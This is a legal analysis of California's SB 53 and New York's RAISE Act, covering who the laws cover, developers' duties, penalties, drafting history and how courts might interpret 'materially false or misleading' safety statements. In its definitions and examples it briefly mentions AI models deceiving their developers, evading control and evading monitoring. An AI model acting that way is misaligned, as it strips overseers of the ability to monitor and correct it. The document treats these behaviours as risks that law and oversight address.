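# Liability for False AI Safety Statements under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

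## What do the California and New York laws require, and of whom?

California and New York each have a law requiring the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish a plan for preventing disasters and to follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The industry uses "frontier" to describe models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

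Both laws require each large developer to write and follow its own safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, in which it chooses its danger thresholds and safeguards. Neither law sets a safety test that a model must pass before release. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks or about its own compliance. If it breaks either rule, the state's attorney general can sue it for money. A developer can break one rule without breaking the other, for example by skipping a test it promised to run without lying about it, or by following its framework while misleading the public about how dangerous a model is.

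### Where the laws came from

Both laws grew out of a California bill, SB 1047, that went a good deal further. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harm", be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A state working group then wrote a report that stressed whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own descendant of SB 1047 that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to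 change it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The rewrite replaced the whole article, dropped a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, and adopted California's definitions and most of its duties almost word for word.

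Many summaries of the RAISE Act therefore describe a version of the law that will never apply. The comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists New York as covering developers that spend over $100 million on computing and counting harm from 100 deaths upward, but the amended law uses neither threshold. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also gives the figure of 100, even though it set out to describe the law as the promised amendment would leave it.

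The current text of New York's law is in New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly counterpart to S. 8828, the Senate bill that Hochul signed. It is codified as article 44-B of the General Business Law. The definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a republished copy checked on 14 November 2026, match the bill, as do the reporting duties in its *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, checked three weeks earlier. Both copies give 3 April 2026 as the date of the last change, as does the official contents page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Regulations could add to the duties, because the rewritten law gave a new state office power to make rules. For filing dates, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from the end of November, relies on official guidance and cites no regulation.

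### Who the laws cover

Coverage depends first on whether a model counts as a frontier model. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification.

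A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the enacted bill, includes a developer that "intends to use" that much computing power, so a company can fall under the law partway through a training run, before it has a product. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law does not cover businesses that only use, license or host someone else's model, or build applications on it. It is less clear whether the law covers a company that takes another firm's frontier model and trains it a little further. On a literal reading, the computing power used in the original run counts toward that company's total, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

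A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a very large corporation counts as large. A start-up that has raised billions but sells almost nothing does not count as large, however much it spends on computing. Only large developers have to write a framework, and only they face the penalties.

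New York's law adds the condition that a frontier model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Having headquarters elsewhere does not exempt a company. Accredited New York colleges are exempt for academic research. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit the technology, but only the legislature can change them.

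### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty refers to catastrophic risk, and the term is narrower than it sounds. Both states define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

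- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both a specified scale of harm and a specified type of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as alternatives, which makes the definition look much wider than it is. A fraud that takes a little money from each of a million people in separate incidents does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. A cyberattack that a person closely directs from start to finish probably does not qualify either, because the model must act without meaningful oversight.

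Some risks do not count as catastrophic even when the harm would be large enough. A developer need not count the risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere (other than from another foundation model), from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value is not property damage. These limits also narrow the misstatement clause, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the developer's management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. An untrue claim about a model's accuracy or its effect on teenagers would therefore normally have to be pursued under some other law.

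### The duties, in the order a developer meets them

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers | On the developer's website | On the developer's website |
| Publish a transparency report at deployment | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | On the developer's website | On the developer's website |
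| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | To the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule its office agrees to |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
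| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | Large developers | No such duty | Before operating in the state; renewed at least every two years |

The framework must address ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model). The states' wording differs slightly. California's provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In both states, the developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version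 and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, which means making it available to third parties. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. The basic report covers the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages and forms of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but not the model's dangers. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. They may black out trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but they must describe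 what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Companies also use models internally, sometimes long before release or with no release planned, and a model that is never released requires no transparency report. The quarterly summaries, which go to the state in confidence, are meant to fill that gap. Guidance cited by the National Law Review sets New York's deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. A California developer can adopt another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the office must agree to it.

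Incident reporting has a high threshold. A critical safety incident is one of four events: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; unauthorized access to, alteration of, or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury; or a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It is the only one of the four events that a developer may have to report before any harm to people or property has occurred. Theft of model weights alone does not trigger a report under this definition.

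California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company in New York therefore cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. The 24-hour disclosure goes to an authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing the regulator's page, reports that this disclosure does not replace the 72-hour report in New York. Either state may designate a federal reporting regime as a substitute if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

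Only New York requires the disclosure statement, in which a large developer gives its trade names, addresses, significant owners and contact people. The developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

### Who receives the reports, and who can sue

Filings under California's law go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states exempt incident reports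 and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but the agencies can share incident reports with other parts of government, and DIGIT must consider passing both the reports and the summaries to the attorney general.

Under both laws, only the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer, can seek the main penalties. DIGIT can itself impose only smaller sums, chiefly $1,000 a day, for missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid fees. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

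The attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a statute. The state has to prove the violation but not that it harmed anyone, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In a damages suit, by contrast, an injured person sues, has to show that the defendant caused the injury, and keeps the compensation. In a criminal case, a conviction can mean prison, and the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil case ordinarily requires only that the claim be more likely true than not.

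The RAISE Act's enforcement provision, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), provides only for a civil penalty, and it rules out reading the act as giving private parties a right to sue. Other articles of the same code allow other remedies or criminal punishment. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*, the attorney general can seek penalties, damages, repayment of money, surrender of profits, and court orders to stop a violation. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 460-I*, violating a third article is a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail.

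SB 53 gives private parties no share in its penalties either, but it lets employees who work on these risks sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Both laws preserve existing rights and remedies under other statutes.

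## Which acts do the laws punish?

An attorney general can seek the main penalties only for acts that the law's penalty section lists. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish, or send to the state, a compliant version of a document the law requires;
- makes a statement that violates the misstatement clause;
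- fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The list in section 1427 of New York's RAISE Act has the same four entries in the same order, and only one involves a false statement.

Commentators nevertheless often describe the laws as mainly punishing lies. Shortly after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the New York Law Journal (2025) wrote that the attorney general could sue large developers "if they do not report as required or make false statements". That leaves out the duty to follow the framework, though the rewritten text was not yet law at the time. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* does list all four grounds for California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists all four for New York.

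The common description is partly right, because most of what the laws compel is information. A company that withholds a required document or incident report leaves the public or the state uninformed, much as a false statement would, but it can do so without saying anything untrue. A company that departs from its own framework breaks the law by its conduct, regardless of what it says. Within each state, the same maximum penalties apply to all four kinds of violation.

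### What the state has to show

The required documents are the framework, any material revision of it with a justification, the transparency report, and the summaries of risk from internal use. Because these documents must be "compliant," publishing something on time is not enough. A framework that covered only nine of the ten required topics would fall short, as would a transparency report that omitted outside evaluators' role. A company that redacted a passage without describing the kind of material removed would probably also be in breach. In each case, the state can prove the violation by showing what is missing.

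The penalties for unreported incidents cover few events, because few meet the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's penalty may also not cover a failure to disclose an emergency. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to "report" an incident to the state office but to "disclose" an imminent danger to an appropriate authority, and the penalty section mentions only a failure to report. A court could well treat a missed 24-hour disclosure as a failure to report, since both duties are in the same section of the act, but a developer could argue that the penalty does not apply.

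The misstatement clause in California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) has two parts. The part about catastrophic risk and its management applies to every frontier developer, and the part about implementing and complying with the framework applies only to large ones. The clause refers simply to "a statement", so on a plain reading it covers interviews, blog posts, legislative testimony and confidential filings as well as the published documents. It does not apply to statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

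The duty to follow the framework, or adherence duty, comes from the same section, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. To prove a breach, the attorney general has to show what the company promised in its framework and that it did not do it. The text does not require the state to prove that anyone was misled, that the company knew about the lapse, or that the lapse made a catastrophe more likely. The good-faith exemption does not apply, because it covers only statements. On paper, then, a broken promise is easier to prove than a lie, provided the promise is definite enough for a court to tell whether the company kept it.

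Some duties have no matching penalty. Both states require a developer that redacts a document to keep the full version for five years, but neither state's list of punishable acts plainly covers throwing it away. The lists also omit the annual review of the framework. That omission matters less because the framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, so a company that skipped a review would usually be breaking its own framework.

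Neither law lists releasing a dangerous model as a violation. Suppose a company publishes a complete framework, follows it, reports the risks accurately, and then releases a model likely to help someone build a weapon. If its framework allowed the release, neither attorney general could seek a penalty under these laws.

### Why a developer cannot simply stay silent

A large developer can't easily avoid making false statements by saying very little, because it must publish a transparency report at each release. The report must cover the developer's risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It is therefore a public account of the developer's own compliance, and the misstatement clause applies to it.

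Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, but the developer releases a model without the test and without first changing the framework. The developer has broken the adherence duty, and its transparency report may add a further violation. If the report claims that the biologists tested the model, the developer has also made a false statement. If the report leaves out the subject of outside evaluators, it is not compliant. If the developer admits in the report that it skipped the test, it commits no further violation, but it has published the evidence for the adherence case. Under a law that punished only false statements, the developer that admitted skipping the test would not be liable.

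The reporting duties are weaker for models that a company uses only internally, which need no transparency report. The company's periodic summary to the state covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but need not include the steps the company took under its framework. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The state could still sue if the framework promised an assessment, but it would have no company report to check for the lapse.

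### What only the misstatement clause covers

The ban on false statements about compliance adds fairly little to the duty to follow the framework. A company's claim to have followed its framework is normally false only if it did not, so a state that can prove the statement false can usually prove the breach too. The false statement is then a second violation. Suing over the breach is safer for the state, because good faith is no defence to it. The ban adds more mainly when a statement is literally true but misleading, such as an advertisement that a company "completed all testing under our framework" when the framework called for almost none.

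The ban on false statements about risk also covers much conduct that the state could not otherwise punish under these laws. Suppose a company follows its framework and accurately summarises its test results in its transparency report. Its chief executive then tells a legislative hearing that the model could not help anyone make a nerve agent, although the company's own tests showed that it could. The company has published its documents and kept its promises, so the state would have to rely on the ban on false statements. The same is true if a company falsely claims to have a safeguard that its framework never mentioned, or misdescribes the dangers of a model still in training, for which no transparency report is due.

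Calling these statutes laws against lying is therefore most accurate for companies' statements about danger. When a company makes a false statement about its own compliance, the state will usually have a second, simpler claim.

### Smaller developers can break the law without penalty

Every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to count as large, is barred from making false statements about catastrophic risk and must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty sections in both states apply only to large frontier developers. Suppose a start-up trains a frontier model, earns $200 million a year, and lies about whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. The start-up has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under that law.

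California's ban still has some effect on smaller developers, because SB 53 protects employees who report a violation regardless of the company's revenue. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster points out, so it provides no sanction of its own against smaller developers that violate its ban. To take action against a smaller developer, either state's attorney general would have to use another statute. In California, that might be the Unfair Competition Law, which broadly prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

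The gap may have come from how legislators redrafted SB 53. In July 2025, the ban and the penalties both applied only to "large developers". An amendment then set a revenue threshold of $100 million for that class. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and created a class of smaller developers with lighter duties. They applied the ban to the smaller developers too but kept the penalties only for large ones. New York then copied this arrangement. California's legislators may also have intended the gap, since they had added the revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups.

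### What a violation can cost

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's is $1 million for every violation. Under both laws the amount depends on the violation's severity, which neither law defines.

Neither law defines what counts as a single violation. In the example of the skipped biology test, a court might count the broken promise and the false report separately. The maximum would then be $2 million in California. In New York it would be $4 million if the court treated the false report as a "subsequent" violation, or less if it reserved that word for companies that a court had already penalised. If a company repeated the same false claim in a system card, a blog post and a legislative hearing, the wording of the laws would support counting either one violation or three.

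New York also penalizes false information in the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The misstatement clause does not cover the statement's ownership and contact details, because they do not concern catastrophic risk or the framework. After giving a company notice and a hearing, DIGIT, the state's AI office, can charge it $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it.

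The rule on disclosure statements is stricter than the misstatement clause in that it has no good-faith exemption and does not require the falsehood to be material. But the daily charge is for failing to correct the information, so a company that fixed a mistake promptly would owe little or nothing. A company that left a mistake in place would need 1,000 days, nearly three years, to owe $1 million. The daily charge comes on top of any other penalty under the act. Because companies must send the disclosure statement to the state, the attorney general could probably sue separately over a missing one.

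### How California's text changed

An early draft of SB 53 was closer to a law against lying than the final version is. In July 2025 the bill required a large developer to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the framework, but did not yet include the words "comply with". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, uses false statements as its example of a violation. It also prints amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to make. One extended the ban on false statements to statements about a company's implementation of its protocol and its compliance with it.

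Under that draft, a company that quietly abandoned its protocol would clearly have been liable only if it lied about doing so. The state could have argued that the company had failed to "implement" the protocol, and one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, already described the bill as requiring developers to follow their protocols. The final wording settled the matter by requiring developers to "comply with" the protocol. That duty had appeared by 2 September, according to an Assembly floor analysis of that day's text, California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

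The July amendments also set penalties according to what the company knew and how much danger it created:

| Type of violation in the July 2025 amendments | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, and nothing if a first offender corrected it within 30 days of notice |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 |
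| Knowing, and with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that |

From 2030, large developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether they had substantially complied with their protocols, and whether any part of a protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill again on 11 September, its new analysis listed the changes legislators had made to answer opponents' concerns. They had dropped the audits, added the good-faith exemption, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

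The final law is less lenient than the cut in the maximum penalty suggests. The earlier $10 million maximum applied only to companies that repeatedly, knowingly and dangerously broke the law. For the two milder types of violation, the maximum rose from $10,000 and $100,000 to $1 million, and first offenders no longer get 30 days to fix the violation. A court would probably still set a small penalty for a late document, because the amount must reflect severity, but the law no longer guarantees this.

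The September changes also altered how the bill treats honest mistakes. July's version set a lower maximum penalty for unknowing violations of any duty. Under the final law, a false statement is not a violation if it was honest and reasonable. A company that unknowingly departs from its framework has no such exemption and can only ask the court to treat the lapse as less severe.

### How New York's text changed

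The RAISE Act originally barred a large developer from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in or regarding documents" that the act required. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version, which Hochul signed in December 2025. The attorney general would have had to prove that the company acted knowingly, and a false remark in an interview would have counted only if it concerned one of those documents. But that version expressly covered omissions, which the current text does not mention.

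Before the March 2026 rewrite, New York's RAISE Act would have punished a much wider range of acts. The attorney general could have sued over a breach of any of the act's main duties, including the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could have asked for a court order as well as money. The rewrite replaced these provisions with California's four grounds and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been.

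| | California: SB 53 | New York: signed December 2025 | New York: amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face the main penalties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| False statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Statements and omissions in or about the required documents | Same as California |
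| State of mind | No need to prove knowledge; good-faith exemption | The company must have acted knowingly | Same as California |
| Failure to follow its own safety plan | Penalty for failing to comply | Duty to "implement" the plan, without the words "comply with" | Penalty for failing to comply |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Not covered | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Not covered |
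| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders in the penalty section | None | Yes | None |

The New York State Senate's December announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, says the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations". That is three times California's maximum fine, but the bill the legislature passed in June set the figure at $30 million.

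Some commentary mixes the two versions of New York's law. A January 2026 analysis by the law firm Jones Walker in the National Law Review gives the amended penalties of $1 million and $3 million but keeps the word "knowingly" and the possibility of a court order, both of which the rewrite later removed. A developer relying on it would wrongly conclude that it could be liable only for statements it knew were false.

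## When is a safety statement "materially false or misleading"?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "materially false or misleading", and no court appears to have interpreted the phrase in either law. Judges usually interpret an undefined legal phrase by looking at how other statutes use it. Four bodies of law could supply a meaning: federal securities law, the Federal Trade Commission's policy on deception, California's Unfair Competition Law, and the law on false claims for government money. They differ mainly in how important a falsehood has to be, and to whom.

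### Four ways to decide what is material

Suppose a developer's system card contains the sentence "Outside biologists tested the model for six weeks before release", when they had it for only six days. The sentence is plainly false, so a case would depend on whether the falsehood was material.

Securities law has the most detailed test. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a document that two companies had sent to shareholders before one bought the other. It held that leaving a fact out is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder who was about to vote. The fact need not have changed the shareholder's vote, but disclosing it would have to significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a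 shareholder *might* consider important, because companies afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivia. The document did not mention that the buyer's president chaired the seller's board. The Court refused to treat that omission as automatically material, because shareholders could already read that the buyer owned 34% of the seller and had five nominees on its ten-member board.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court extended this test to Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. For an event that may never happen, courts must consider both its probability and its size. A catastrophe is large by definition, so even a small change in its probability could matter to an investor. The six-week sentence would still be a close case. A rushed test might raise the chance of a disaster or a lawsuit, but if the card reported the biologists' findings accurately, the length of the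 test might add little to the total mix. A judge would probably not dismiss the case early, because the Court left materiality to whoever hears the evidence unless the answer is obvious.

Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choices about the product. Few people who use a chatbot to draft emails would switch to another one because of the length of a biology test. But the Commission presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. The state would therefore begin with a presumption in its favor, and the developer would need evidence that its customers did not care about the claim.

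Under California's Unfair Competition Law, courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. The California Supreme Court applied that test to advertisements for sugary cereal in *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983). The state does not have to show that anyone believed the claim or lost money, and even a true statement can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive. The attorney general can seek a court order and a penalty for each violation, as in *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General's complaint against the carmaker. Most readers would believe the six-week sentence, so the state would probably win. However, this test focuses more on deception than on importance, and SB 53 includes the word "materially", so a court that borrowed the test would probably have to add a threshold of importance.

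The test least favourable to the state comes from the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the federal government. In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed a public health programme for counselling by unqualified staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation about compliance must be material to the government's decision to pay, and called that standard "demanding". More generally, materiality depends on the effect on the recipient's "likely or actual behavior" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Approves Implied False Certification Theory*).

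Neither state pays the developer or approves the release of its models, so the attorney general could not point to such a decision. The attorney general's best argument would be that officials would have opened an investigation if they had known about the six days. The Court also said that if the government paid a claim while knowing about the violation, that was strong evidence against materiality. By analogy, a developer could argue that its exaggeration was immaterial because the state had ignored similar ones. *Escobar at Ten*, by Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, says that courts still struggle with this test.

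### Material to whom?

A court could keep the securities test but replace the reasonable shareholder with a reasonable official or member of the public who wants to know how dangerous the model is. An investor or customer is probably not the most suitable reader, because the two AI laws are not about buying shares or subscriptions. The New York State Senate says in the findings at the start of the RAISE Act's rewritten text that mandatory disclosure is meant to provide "the government and the public with timely and accurate information". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as relying on transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

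Treating safety statements as immaterial because members of the public have no decision to make would exclude almost every false statement about catastrophic risk from the ban, leaving it with little effect. A developer could argue for this on the ground that people do not vote on a model's release, and most could not avoid the consequences of a catastrophe by choosing a different chatbot.

The six-week sentence would probably be material to such a reader. Transparency reports have to cover the role of outside evaluators, and a developer would have a hard time arguing that a fact the legislature specifically asked for was unimportant. A small error, such as 40 days instead of 42, would not be material.

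### Does "materially" apply to "misleading" too?

Both laws ban "a materially false or misleading statement". "Materially" probably applies to both "false" and "misleading", because an adverb placed before two adjectives joined by "or" normally modifies both, and it would be odd to punish trivially misleading statements but not trivially false ones. A state is therefore unlikely to succeed in arguing that "materially" applies only to "false" and that even a trivially misleading statement is a violation.

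Securities rules support the same reading. Rule 10b-5, which *ESG Securities Fraud* (2022) reprints, refers to a "material fact" in its bans on both untrue statements and misleading omissions. The first version of the RAISE Act banned "false or materially misleading" statements, which would have made any knowing falsehood a violation, however minor. The rewrite moved "materially" before "false," presumably so that minor falsehoods would no longer count.

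### Which statements count?

The clause covers private statements as well as public ones, so a false assurance about biological-weapons risk violates it whether a developer gives it to one corporate customer on a sales call or publishes it on a website. The attorney general would be much less likely to hear about the sales call.

The ban applies to statements a developer makes, so a court may have to decide who speaks for the company. A chief executive giving an interview almost certainly does. The answer is less clear for a researcher posting about his own work from a personal account, and would probably depend on whether posting was part of his job.

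Filings with the state usually count as well. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes New York's confidential risk summaries and incident reports as explicitly subject to the ban, but the law's text does not name those filings. They fall under the ban only if they concern catastrophic risk, its management, or the framework, and some incident reports might not. If a developer lost control of a model and one person was injured, the developer would have to report it, but one injury is far below the scale of a catastrophe, so a false account of the incident might fall outside the ban. The state could still argue that the developer had failed to report the incident as the law requires.

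### Half-truths and omissions

A statement can mislead without containing anything false. In *Escobar*, the Court described half-truths as statements that tell the truth "only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds Implied Certification Liability, While Emphasizing Materiality Requirement*, 2016). Because both AI laws ban misleading statements as well as false ones, they almost certainly cover half-truths. If a system card reports that a model failed nine tests of its ability to help make a nerve agent, but leaves out that it passed the tenth and hardest one, the developer has misled its readers.

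In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even when a regulation required the company to disclose the missing information. A pure omission is silence that carries no special meaning in the circumstances (Mondaq, 2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion gives the example of a child who ate a whole cake, who makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

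The misstatement clause probably also distinguishes silence from half-truths, because it bans statements and does not mention omissions. The distinction matters most outside the required documents, since the state can already seek a penalty for an incomplete transparency report. A developer does not violate the clause by never mentioning a worrying test result in interviews, but it may if its chief executive discusses the test results and leaves that one out.

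Warnings about risk can also be half-truths. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data *could* harm its business, after such misuse had already happened. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a securities claim over that warning proceed, according to Bracewell's *Triggers and Risks* (2025). The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. State courts interpreting SB 53 would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but its reasoning fits AI developers closely. If a system card warned that a model "could attempt to evade monitoring" when the model had already done so during training, most readers would take the warning to mean that it had not happened.

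### Opinions and forecasts

Many statements about AI risk are judgments, such as "we believe the risk is low". The leading case on such statements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued Omnicare under a provision that makes a company liable for an "untrue statement of a material fact" in a registration statement, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

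The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if the opinion includes a false supporting fact. It can also be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that announced "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. But a company would not have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

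By this standard, an AI developer's statement that "we believe the risk is low" would be misleading if the developer had run no relevant tests, or if its own specialists had advised that the risk was high. It would not be misleading just because one evaluator out of seven disagreed. The setting also matters. The Court observed that investors do not expect a formal filing to contain "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments", and readers of a system card probably don't expect them there either. Listeners would assume less about the basis for a quick answer on a podcast.

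Unlike the securities provision, the AI laws ban false statements without using the word "fact". The Court relied on that word, and it noted that a ban on untrue statements "full stop" would have included opinions. An attorney general could therefore argue that a wrong opinion about catastrophic risk is a false statement, even if it was sincere. The developer would then have to rely on the good-faith exemption. The result might often be the same, because the exemption also depends on sincerity and a reasonable basis, but the developer would probably have to prove both.

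Leaving out "we believe" makes a statement legally riskier for the developer. The Court contrasted "the coffee is hot", which expresses certainty, with "I think the coffee is hot", which does not. "The risk is low" is phrased as a fact, although a court might still treat it as an opinion because "low" has no fixed meaning. If the developer's framework defines "low" as a score below a set threshold, the statement becomes a factual claim that a court can check.

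Forecasts work much like opinions. If a developer predicts that its safeguards will stop misuse, whether that statement is false depends on what the developer knew when it made the prediction. Someone later getting around the safeguards does not by itself make it false. Federal securities law gives many companies a separate safe harbour for forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. Neither AI law has one, although a warning still affects how a reasonable reader would understand the forecast.

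### Vague praise

Courts generally do not impose liability for puffery, meaning praise too vague to test, like "We are deeply committed to safety." In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted puffery with a "determinate, verifiable statement", such as a claim that a company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market.

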